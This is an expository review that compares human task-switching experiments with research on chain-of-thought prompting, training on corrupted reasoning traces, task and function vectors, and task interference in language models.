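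Logan and Bundesen would suggest that this cost could come from reading the cue. Swainson, Prosser and Yamaguchi (2024) examined this in *Preparing a task is sufficient to generate a subsequent task-switch cost*. They gave each task two cues, "COLOUR" and "HUE" for one and "SHAPE" and "FORM" for the other. The 40 participants pressed a key with the left hand to say which task the cue meant. On completed trials, they then saw a coloured shape and responded to it with the right hand. This let the researchers time cue reading separately from the task.

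A new cue for the same task slowed the left-hand responses, but a change of task did not slow them further. A new cue alone did not slow the right-hand responses, but a change of task slowed them by 89 milliseconds after cue-only trials and by 172 milliseconds after completed ones. So preparing a task without performing it caused about half as much switching delay as preparing and performing it, and it affected how people did the next task, not just how they read the next cue.

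The 89 milliseconds might still have come from whatever task people had performed before the cue-only trial. Swainson and colleagues tested this with two sequences. In one, people performed task A, saw a cue for B, and then performed A again. In the other, they performed B, saw a cue for A, and then performed A. If only performing a task affected later trials, people should have been faster at the end of the first sequence, because they were returning to the task they had last performed. They were 84 milliseconds slower, so the cue for a task they didn't perform affected them more than the task they had performed just before it.

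However, people in this experiment pressed a key to name the task even on cue-only trials. Although they were not responding to an item, choosing and making this response may have strengthened the preparation.

### Yamaguchi and Swainson's seven experiments

In earlier studies, cue-only trials were rare, never came twice in a row, and were shorter than completed trials. Yamaguchi and Swainson wanted to know whether the cost would remain if the two kinds of trial differed only in whether a stimulus appeared.

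The seven experiments ran online, each with 39 or 40 people in the final analysis. The cue was the word "COLOUR" or "SHAPE", and the stimulus was a red or green square or diamond. In Experiment 1, half the trials were cue-only, with a blank screen in place of the stimulus so that they lasted as long as a completed trial could. The later experiments changed one condition at a time and kept most of the earlier changes.

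| Experiment | Change from the one before | Preparation interval | Cost after completed trials | Cost after cue-only trials | Extra errors after cue-only trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trials matched, half of them cue-only | 1,500 ms | 86 ms | −11 ms | 2.15 points |
| 2 | A quarter of trials cue-only | 1,500 ms | 75 ms | −18 ms | 1.58 points |
| 3 | Cue visible for 200 ms, not 1,000 | 1,500 ms | 68 ms | −9 ms | 0.12 points |
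| 4 | No extra blank screen on cue-only trials | 1,500 ms | 61 ms | −4 ms | 1.37 points |
| 5 | Ten seconds allowed for a response, not two | 1,500 ms | 68 ms | 48 ms | 0.61 points |
| 6 | Shorter preparation interval on all trials | 300 ms | 121 ms | 103 ms | 2.01 points |
| 7 | Half of trials cue-only again | 300 ms | 76 ms | 57 ms | 0.58 points |

After completed trials, switching tasks made responses slower and less accurate, and both effects were statistically significant in every experiment. After cue-only trials, the slowing was significant only in Experiments 6 and 7, where the preparation interval was short. The proportion of cue-only trials made little difference, and neither did a long interval on the cue-only trial, which earlier researchers had thought people needed in order to prepare.

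Yamaguchi and Swainson infer that a switch cost has at least two sources, a short-lived one that arises early, when a person reads the cue and identifies the task, and a longer-lasting one that arises when the person responds to a stimulus. The longer-lasting one might occur because performing a task makes people suppress the alternative, for example, or link the stimulus and the response in memory. Both sides of the earlier dispute could then be partly right, with Lenartowicz's group correct that preparation is enough to produce a cost and Schuch and Koch correct that choosing a response adds to it.

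Two results complicate that summary. In Experiment 1, where the trials were most closely matched, people made significantly more errors when they switched after a cue-only trial. The increase was 2.15 percentage points, not significantly different from the 3.42-point increase after a completed trial. So the cue had some lasting effect, on accuracy instead of speed. In Experiment 5, the 48-millisecond slowdown from switching after a cue-only trial narrowly missed significance, but it also did not differ significantly from the 68-millisecond slowdown after a completed trial.

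Each task in these experiments also had only one cue, so the cue changed whenever the task did. With 300 milliseconds to prepare, people may still have been reading the new cue when the stimulus arrived, and this may explain some of the switch cost in Experiments 6 and 7. Swainson and colleagues ruled out this explanation for their 89-millisecond cost, but it remains possible here.

The claim that prepared task sets fade faster is inferred from comparing experiments with different participants. About 3,000 milliseconds passed between the cue on a cue-only trial and the stimulus on the next trial in Experiment 4, but only about 600 in Experiment 6. The old task set therefore had less time to fade in Experiment 6, but people also had less time to replace it with the new one. Yamaguchi and Swainson think the interval on the second trial mattered most, because earlier experimenters had found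 costs after cue-only trials with long intervals. Meiran's method of fixing the total time and moving only the cue would help settle this, but Yamaguchi and Swainson did not use it.

It is also unclear whether performing a task makes its after-effect stronger or only longer. The cost after cue-only trials was nearly as large as after completed trials in Experiments 6 and 7, which suggests that performance mainly prolongs the effect, but it was only about half as large in the two-handed experiment. Yamaguchi and Swainson mention that people may find it harder to let go of an unfinished task, which could have inflated the cost after cue-only trials, but they did not test this.

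### Using the design elsewhere

In these experiments, the experimenter announces a task, withholds the item, and measures what happens without it. The result cannot come from work on an item, because none has been presented.

Any version of the design would need some precautions from the human experiments. Each task needs at least two cues, because otherwise an effect of the task can't be distinguished from an effect of the words that announced it. The design also needs sequences like Swainson and colleagues' A, B, A, in which the announced task and the last performed task have opposite effects. The experimenter should measure more than once, because a null result after a long delay does not show that the person never prepared. If Yamaguchi and Swainson had stopped after Experiment 4, they might have concluded that preparation has almost no after-effect on speed.

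A cue-only trial gives good evidence that a task set was prepared, because the set interferes with a different task. But even with more precautions, the trial can't measure how much the set would have helped with the task it was for. Measuring that requires presenting the item and comparing performance with and without time to prepare, as Meiran did. Preparation made his participants between 120 and 177 milliseconds faster. Even when well prepared, they took about half a second to make the judgement, as they still had to look at the face and find out where it was.

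## The first controls on chain-of-thought prompts

In Meiran's experiments, people learned which task to do before they saw the item, so he could vary their preparation separately from their work on the item. Chain-of-thought demonstrations also prepare a model for a task, but they make it write more before it answers, so a better score could come from the preparation or from the writing. Wei and colleagues ran three controls for this in the January 2022 paper that named the method.

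### Equations, dots and late reasoning

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) tested LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, two large Google models of that time. The ordinary prompt for word problems had eight demonstrations, each with a question, written working and an answer. Three controls kept the questions and answers but changed the working. One replaced it with an equation, another replaced it with as many dots as the problem's equation had characters, and the third moved it after the answer. The model then followed the same pattern on each new question.

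LaMDA's accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| What the demonstrations show | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Working, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then working | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

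MAWPS is a set of word problems that are mostly easier than those in GSM8K. In the last-letters task, the model joins the final letters of two words, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". In the coin task, it reads who flipped a coin and who did not, then answers whether the coin is still heads up, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Equations alone did not help on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues concluded that its questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one step. In one question, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20, and the task is to find his total. With full working, LaMDA wrote that 4 × 1.25 = 5 and answered 9. With only an equation, it wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. The expression equals 9, which is the right total by coincidence, but LaMDA also miscalculated it. On SVAMP, a simpler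 set, equations raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for full working.

The dots tested whether a model only needs more tokens before it answers. They didn't help, but the test was weak. The number of dots matched the number of characters in the problem's equation, so the model got far fewer tokens than a chain would give it. For the ping-pong problem, the equation has fewer than 20 characters, while the chain has more than 50 words. The models also hadn't been trained to use dots. Later experiments have found gains from filler tokens in some larger models.

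Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning steps to after the answer to test whether demonstrations help only by calling up relevant knowledge. Reading eight worked problems might activate what a model has learned about arithmetic, which could raise its accuracy whatever it writes next. The model reads the demonstrations before answering in either version of the prompt. But when it has to answer first, its own steps come too late to affect the answer, because each token's state depends only on earlier tokens. If the demonstrations raised accuracy entirely without the model's own steps, most of the gain should have remained, but almost none did on any of the tasks in the table.

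This result is consistent with an indirect effect. The ordinary demonstrations may create a task set for writing steps, and the steps then raise accuracy, whereas the reordered demonstrations, which give the answer before the explanation, prevent the steps from contributing. The control also has a gap, because the reordered demonstrations may create a task set for quick answers. So reading worked examples is not enough to raise accuracy, but demonstrations that put the working first could still create a helpful task set that the reordered ones do not.

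Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in a correct GSM8K answer, and the reasoning was sound in all but two. We would expect this if the model used the steps to compute the answer, but a model that already had the answer could also write sound reasoning for it.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no demonstrations in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They then gave the model the whole text again, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the answer from what it wrote next. For the baseline, they started the reply directly with an answer phrase.

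Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The phrase raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

The phrase is the same for every question and contains no arithmetic, so it can only change how the model deals with the question. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, some of which encouraged reasoning while others were misleading or irrelevant. These are ten of them:

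| Phrase at the start of the reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
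| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

Accuracy with the irrelevant phrases was no higher than the 17.7% baseline, so adding a sentence to the prompt is not enough to raise it. One of the misleading phrases is a poor control because a model that reasons well and then gives a wrong answer has followed it.

The result for "First," is more informative. The word has nothing to do with thinking, but a reply that begins with it will naturally continue as a list of steps. It worked nearly as well as the full sentence, so the phrases' benefit is probably largely indirect, coming from their effect on what the model writes next.

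The phrase also helped much less on problems that needed few steps. On two sets of word problems that don't need several steps, accuracy went from 74.6% to 78.0% and from 72.2% to 69.6%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. If the phrase worked by making the model more careful in general, it should have helped on these too. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, similarly found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and logic, both in more than 100 papers and in their own tests of 14 models.

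Kojima and colleagues also gave the model worked demonstrations from the wrong task. With demonstrations from CommonsenseQA, the model scored 27.0% on MultiArith, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic demonstrations. The same demonstrations did better on AQUA-RAT, whose algebra questions are multiple-choice like CommonsenseQA's, raising accuracy from 22.4% to 31.9%, compared with 39.0% with algebra demonstrations. So seeing reasoning before an answer does not make a model reason well about every task, and part of what it takes from demonstrations is probably the form of the answer.

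None of these comparisons isolates a direct effect, because a phrase that changes the model's state also changes the text the model writes. Measuring a direct effect would require giving the model the phrase and then forcing it to answer immediately.

### Demonstrations with invalid steps

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, asked whether the working in the demonstrations has to be correct. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The correct working is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. Wang and colleagues replaced it with 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, and then subtracted an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

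Wang and colleagues rewrote every demonstration in the prompt in this way and tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K questions. Other versions of the prompt started from correct working and shuffled its numbers and wording, or replaced both so that the working was about something else. In one of those, the question about chocolates is followed by a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair. They marked the model's answers and counted how many of the intermediate numbers needed for each problem appeared in its chain of thought.

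| Working in the demonstrations | Needed numbers in the model's chain | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | not measured | 15.4% |
| Correct | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 39.8% | 39.5% |
| In the wrong order | 25.2% | 23.1% |
| About something else | 9.6% | 11.0% |

Invalid working added 24.1 points, about 73% of the 33.1 points that correct working added. Wang and colleagues' figure of "over 80-90%" is a share of the total score, which includes what the model could do without any working. Relevance and order mattered much more than validity. When the working was about something else, the model did worse than with no working.

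Wrong steps in the prompt work nearly as well as right ones, but the model still writes its own steps for the new question, and those may matter. Suppose the faulty chocolate demonstration comes before the question about the cafeteria's apples. The prompt now contains a useless 10, a useless 45 and an unexplained 6. The model writes 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. This answer doesn't depend on any of the faulty results in the demonstration. It may well depend on the 3, which the experiment didn't change. Testing that step would mean changing it in the model's own chain, as later experimenters did.

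Wang and colleagues found that when the model answered correctly after invalid demonstrations, it had nearly always reached the answer by valid steps, which looked just like the steps it wrote after correct demonstrations. They concluded that the model had learned to reason during training, and that the demonstrations mainly showed it what form the output should take. In other words, the demonstrations create a task set for writing relevant steps in a sensible order, but this set does not include the method for solving the problem.

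The irrelevant demonstrations gave the model a bad task set. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the chains the model wrote after them, and in 15 it had wandered off the question, often to stock topics such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses. Across the prompts in the table, accuracy falls as the model writes down a smaller share of the needed numbers. This is good evidence for an indirect effect, because the prompt changed the steps and the answers changed with them. But it doesn't prove that the answers depended on the steps, since a prompt that distracts the model could harm both separately.

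### What these prompts add now

All three studies used models that usually answered immediately unless the prompt led them to reason. Many current models reason in writing without being prompted to, so adding the phrase often changes little.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested the prompt "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K with three small models from 2024. It raised the accuracy of Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, from 83.8% to 86.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, which is not specialised in mathematics, improved from 67.3% to 81.4%.

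One of Llama's answers without the phrase suggests a reason for the larger gain. Asked how much water is in a mixture of two drinks, Llama began with "16 liters", then worked out the correct answer, 15, but went back to 16 at the end. Putting the answer before the reasoning also failed in Wei and colleagues' control, so the phrase may help Llama by making it reason first. However, Pushkin and colleagues chose this example to show a difference between the models, and Llama sometimes reasons first without the phrase.

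Worked demonstrations have lost even more of their value. In the same tests, demonstrations from the GSM8K training questions lowered Mathstral's accuracy to 74.2% at best and Qwen's to 87.6%. Mathstral reached 83.6% with demonstrations it wrote itself, and 85.5% if it wrote them after "Let's think step by step". Most of the loss therefore seems to come from imitating an unfamiliar style.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), Cheng, Pan and colleagues told a wider range of open models to reason step by step, then added demonstrations. The demonstrations rarely helped the stronger models but still helped older ones such as LLaMA2-7B. Some of their apparent benefit in earlier tests came from scoring software that took the last number in the reply and missed answers in the format the instruction asked for. Replacing words in the demonstrations with "XXX" usually did little harm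 to Qwen2.5 models' performance, whereas irrelevant working had severely hurt text-davinci-002's. Evidently, a model that already has a suitable task set makes little use of the examples.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly on 198 difficult science questions, asking each question 25 times. For models with built-in reasoning, the phrase improved average accuracy by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but reduced it by 3.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replies took 20% to 80% longer. Models without built-in reasoning gained more, up to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but these gains were relative to the instruction to answer directly, and many of these models reasoned by default when given neither instruction.

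There are still large exceptions. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, reports that a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of its test. Several other models got worse with the same prompt, partly for the trivial reason that they made formatting errors. At another level, most models that reasoned first often failed to produce the required data format. The share of Mistral-7B's replies in a valid format fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

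Written reasoning may still help even when the phrase adds little, because models often write out their working without it. Ariel and colleagues used the same phrase when comparing requested answers with forced ones, and they also varied how they asked for a final answer. Their 29 open models answered essentially every GSM8K question at length when the prompt did not mention written working, and still did so a third of the time when it forbade working "under any circumstances".

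These changes of wording test for direct effects, because an instruction that changed accuracy by changing the model's state should have done so even when the model had no room to write. The average accuracy of forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings. When the models were free to write, the wording did change their accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy rose with the share of long answers in every model where that share varied substantially between four of the wordings. So these instructions seem to have worked almost entirely through the text they led the models to write. But all of them were about whether to show working, and an instruction meant to prepare a model for a particular kind of problem might have a larger direct effect.

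### Wrong and scrambled reasoning in training

Wang and colleagues' question also applies to training data. Does a model still learn to answer correctly if the reasoning in its training examples is wrong?

In *Beyond Semantics*, models learned to solve mazes even when their training text contained search steps from other mazes. The paper trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The training text for each maze included a trace, which is a log of the cells that a standard search algorithm examined, followed by a correct path. For a second set of models, the paper swapped the traces between mazes, so that each trace had the right form but belonged to a different maze. After 500,000 examples, a model trained with correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, one trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%, and one trained on paths alone solved 10.0%.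 The paper also trained and tested a separate pair of models on a different type of maze, where the model with swapped traces solved 89.1% and the one with correct traces solved 56.2%.

When the swapped-trace models wrote a correct path, the trace before it was never a valid search of that maze. The gain over paths alone must therefore have another source, and there are at least two possible explanations. The long trace may give the model room for unwritten computation, as filler tokens would, or learning to write traces may teach the model about mazes in general, which could help even if the trace did nothing at the time of answering. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The answer is also a list of moves, so the model can still work step by step while it writes the path.

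As the researchers swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They inferred that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model can learn either to use the contents of the traces or to ignore them, but a mixture of swapped and unswapped traces makes both strategies unreliable.

The result does not carry over to every task. Puduppully and colleagues' arithmetic models, which were also trained on working from other problems, did far worse on long problems than a model trained on correct working. But the result does extend beyond small models. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes experiments in which existing Llama and Qwen models learned to answer factual questions better from incorrect traces than from correct ones.

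Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested how several kinds of damage to training chains affected a larger model that could already reason. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains from another model and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 54.2% before this training and 66.3% after training on correct chains. It scored 63.1% after training on chains that ended in a wrong answer, and 62.0% after training on correct chains with 70% of their digits replaced at random. When the researchers replaced all the digits, the score fell to 2.7%.

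Li and colleagues concluded that the structure of a chain matters far more than its content, but the collapse suggests a different explanation. A random replacement is the correct digit one time in ten. With 70% of digits replaced, the correct digit still appears 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and each wrong digit only 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies and wrote the most likely digit would still write correct steps, so, as with Leah's chocolates, it need not repeat the errors in its examples. With every digit replaced, the correct digit is no more common than any other, so the model can't learn the correct steps from these frequencies.

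Shuffling the steps of every chain did much more harm than replacing most of the digits. The average was 56.1%, barely above the score before training, even though an intact written solution still followed each chain. Swapped traces did no such harm in the maze experiments, but those models started with no abilities and had 500,000 examples from which to learn to ignore the trace. Qwen2.5-32B could already reason in order, and training on a few thousand shuffled examples probably made it worse at this.

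## Task vectors: moving a task state from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied an internal state from a prompt with demonstrations into a prompt without any, to change the model's task set without changing what it writes before its answer. All their tasks had one-token answers, so the model could not write steps first.

### How the transfer works

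To get a task vector for naming a country's capital, an experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, Norway →". At a chosen layer, the experimenter copies the model's internal state at the last arrow. This state, a long list of numbers, is the task vector.

The experimenter then gives the model a new prompt containing only "Peru →". When the network reaches the chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the arrow's state with the task vector and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The answer is correct if the next token is "Lima".

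Hendel and colleagues call Norway a dummy query. It keeps the answer for Peru out of the copied state, which can depend on everything in the prompt up to the last arrow. If the first prompt had ended in "Peru →", that state might already have contained "Lima", and the experiment would only have moved a finished answer. With Norway in that place, the state may contain something about Norway, perhaps even "Oslo", but it cannot contain the answer for Peru. The layers above the insertion have to compute that answer, and because they have no demonstrations to use, they depend on the vector to identify the task.

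Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven open models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. They chose the layer by trying each one on a separate set of questions, and the best was always somewhere in the middle of the network. On average, the task vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models achieved with demonstrations, whereas the bare prompt reached only 10–20%. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B:

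| Task | Bare prompt | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |

This is a large direct effect of a task set. But the bare prompt is a very weak baseline, because "Peru →" contains no instruction about what to do with Peru. Much of the gain from 17% to 84% probably comes from giving the model that missing instruction. A mathematics problem normally includes its own instruction, so a task vector might add much less there, just as Mehrafarin and Konstas's average directions added nothing to their direct prompts.

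### What the vector contains

If the vector represents the task, it should not depend much on the particular demonstrations or dummy query. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task with LLaMA 7B, changing both each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks.

They also tested vectors that conflicted with the prompt's demonstrations. In one test, the demonstrations showed the past tense ("go → went"), but the inserted vector came from a prompt that showed the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The copied state can evidently override demonstrations that are still in the prompt.

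A vector could also work by making certain answers more likely, without specifying a rule. For instance, it might favour the names of capital cities, and the word "Peru" would then be enough to select Lima. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with a related method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

Each layer of a transformer has several attention operations, called heads, that run in parallel. Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that carry task information. They gave a model demonstrations with shuffled answers, so that it could not infer the task, and restored one head at a time to its average output on correct demonstrations. They then took the heads that did most to bring back the right answer (ten in GPT-J) and summed their average outputs for a task to get what they called a function vector. They added this vector to the existing state, whereas Hendel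 and colleagues replaced the state. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one question.

Across six tasks, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the model could answer correctly with ten demonstrations. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "x" means' with an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

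Todd and colleagues tested whether a list of favoured words was enough by building substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 words as the originals. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so the original vector must contain something more. Accuracy on capitals fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, with a wide margin of error. Narrowing the choice to likely answers may therefore explain much of the result on capitals, which makes that task weaker evidence for a stored rule than antonyms.

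### How demonstrations add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how several demonstrations produce one function vector. They prevented the last token from reading all but one of the demonstrations and recorded the vector that resulted. After doing this for each demonstration in turn, they tried to rebuild the full vector as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

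Here v is the vector from the whole prompt, vᵢ is the vector from demonstration i alone, and wᵢ is the weight for that position in the prompt. The rebuilt vectors were close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They also had most of the originals' effect on answers. Most of these results come from Gemma 2 2B, with three, five or ten demonstrations.

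The attention heads that form the task vector normally attend more to later demonstrations and to unambiguous ones. The pair "put → put" is ambiguous because it fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "go → went" fits only the first. In one set of prompts with three unambiguous demonstrations out of ten, those three received 32% of the attention when the demonstrations could not attend to each other and 61% when they could.

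A state prepared with a dummy query is enough to make a model do a task, but the state it forms in an ordinary prompt may also depend on the question. Wang and colleagues replaced the question in prompts whose demonstrations were unclear, and overall attention from the last token to the demonstrations usually fell. In tasks about capital letters, the question also helped determine which demonstrations received attention.

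If the effects of demonstrations add up, a prompt that mixes two tasks should produce a vector between the vectors for each task. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, had already found this pattern in Llama-3 8B. When they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors, the model gave substantial probability to the correct answers for both tasks. In another test, they prompted Llama-3 70B with sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, then asked for 91 + 83. It gave each of the four correct forms a probability between 11% and 52%. But once a model has written its first token, it tends to continue with only one of the tasks.

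Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed that an inserted task vector works like a single demonstration that blends all the originals. They derived a limit on such vectors from a simplified transformer, in which a blended demonstration with input a and output b turns any new input x into

Wx = (a · x) b

The bracket is a single number, so every output is a multiple of b. If the task works in both directions, such as swapping lowercase and uppercase letters, then Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y must then be multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c can only be 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks the vector can perform are therefore copying its input and reversing its sign.

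With a task vector, Llama-7B failed on most two-way tasks. It changed lowercase letters to uppercase 91% of the time and uppercase to lowercase 99%. When the task combined both directions, it scored 100% with demonstrations but only 55% with the vector, where it usually found the right letter but not the right case. Copying worked well, as the theory predicts. So did antonyms, which Dong and colleagues compare to reversing a sign.

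The theory is only a rough guide to real models, though, so its explanation for the failure on two-way tasks is less certain than the failure itself. Taken literally, the formula would also prevent one vector from producing both "Lima" and "Oslo", since both would have to be multiples of b. Real models can produce both from one vector, presumably because they learned the capitals in training and the vector only has to indicate that the task calls for them.

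A single vector can also miss a task set that a model has. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch to infer a hidden formula from examples. A three-layer model given a vector copied from one layer had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. It did even better when given the examples themselves. In deeper models, information about the task seemed to spread over several layers, which made it harder to capture in one vector.

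### Tasks with more than one step

Most of these tasks need a single lookup or a small change to a word. They are much more like Watt's word-association tasks than like a mathematics problem. Hendel and colleagues warn that harder tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector.

In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested task vectors on 3,096 tasks with Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B, and used another language model to score the answers. The vectors worked well on only a small share of the tasks, mostly those that required a single change. Given "It's crucial to save water" and a vector for the imperative, Llama correctly wrote "Save water." Given "Banana, Pen, Shark" and a vector for sorting items by type, it repeated the three words in different orders, although it labelled each word correctly when given demonstrations.

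One vector was enough for Llama to translate a whole sentence into French, so length alone does not explain the failures. Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that a task with several parts has several task states, which the model forms one after another as it writes. They tested this by asking Llama to turn descriptions of cars into short records of colour, city and model. The last demonstration described a green car in Berlin, and the new description was of a grey car in Vancouver. They inserted a state from each point in the Berlin record at each point in the Vancouver record.

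The state from just before "green" made the model write "gray", the new car's colour. The state from just before "Berlin" didn't produce "gray", but it worked where the model had to write "Vancouver". So each state specified which detail to look up, but not the answer itself. The state at the arrow, where experimenters usually take a task vector, didn't produce any of these later parts.

This is only one example, but it suggests that when a task has several parts, the task set may change as the model writes instead of being complete before it starts. The parts in this example were also independent, since a model can find the city without knowing the colour, but in the apple problem it needs the 3 before it can calculate 3 + 6.

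Todd and colleagues came closer to dependent steps by combining vectors. To make a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". GPT-J got 60% right with this combined vector, compared with 32% from ten demonstrations and 15% from a function vector extracted for the whole task. But for translating the last word into French, it got only 6% right with a vector built the same way, compared with 45% from demonstrations. Even the successful task has only two steps, which the model can do in one forward pass.

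*AlgoTrace* (2025) also works with parts of a procedure. It extracts a vector for a single operation, such as finding the nearest neighbour when planning a route, and tests whether these vectors can be combined or moved to other problems. No one appears to have put a long calculation with dependent steps into one vector and had a model complete it without writing out the steps.

There is good reason to expect this to fail, because a task vector can specify a procedure but does not add layers to the network. The layers above the insertion, roughly half the network, still have to carry out every step. If a vector did help with a fifteen-operation problem, it would probably do so indirectly, by making the model write the steps. Researchers have since steered models into starting a written chain in this way.

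### Switching tasks in a conversation

If demonstrations leave a task state behind, an earlier task might interfere with a later one, as it does in people. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four models conversations in which several turns of one task came before a question from another. They filled in the correct answers for the earlier turns, then compared accuracy on the final question with accuracy on the same question asked alone.

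The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions after six earlier turns:

| Earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More algebra | +16.2% | +0.3% | −1.4% | +32.9% |
| Summarising news | −10.4% | −7.6% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
| Judging film reviews | +1.8% | −9.2% | −13.1% | +12.2% |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1% | −7.6% | −12.3% | −8.5% |

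Switching tasks usually hurt performance, but Mistral did better on algebra after judging film reviews. Some margins of error are large, such as 11.3 points for GPT-3.5 after summarization. When the final question was about a film review, switching changed accuracy by less than 3%, except for Llama's 5.3% drop after algebra. Gupta and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how different two tasks were and how much the switch hurt performance.

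These figures use a question with nothing before it as the baseline, so they are not switch costs in the human sense, which are measured against a repeat of the same task. The first row of the table does repeat the task, but the earlier algebra questions came with correct answers, so they also served as demonstrations. Subtracting one row from another would mix interference from the old task with the loss of useful examples.

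Some of the harm may come from the sheer amount of irrelevant material in the six news summaries, rather than from the old task. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "attentional residue" for the effect of irrelevant material on later reasoning within one prompt, even when the task never changes. A fair test would need a comparison prompt with earlier text of the same length but no competing task.

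Gupta and colleagues also measured how much less likely a model became to give its original answer when the earlier turns were included. This measure has a similar problem, because it reflects sensitivity to earlier text in general. For Llama on algebra, it was 9.9 after film reviews but 31.5 after more algebra, where the task had not changed.

*Small transformer architectures for task switching* (2025) describes a design closer to the human experiments. A small model predicts the next number in a sequence, and control tokens signal a change of rule, for example from adding one to copying earlier numbers in reverse. The rule changes every three to nine symbols, so an experimenter could compare the first prediction after a change with later ones under the same rule. There still seems to be no equivalent test of large language models with matched repeat trials, two cues for each task, and trials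 that give a cue but no item.

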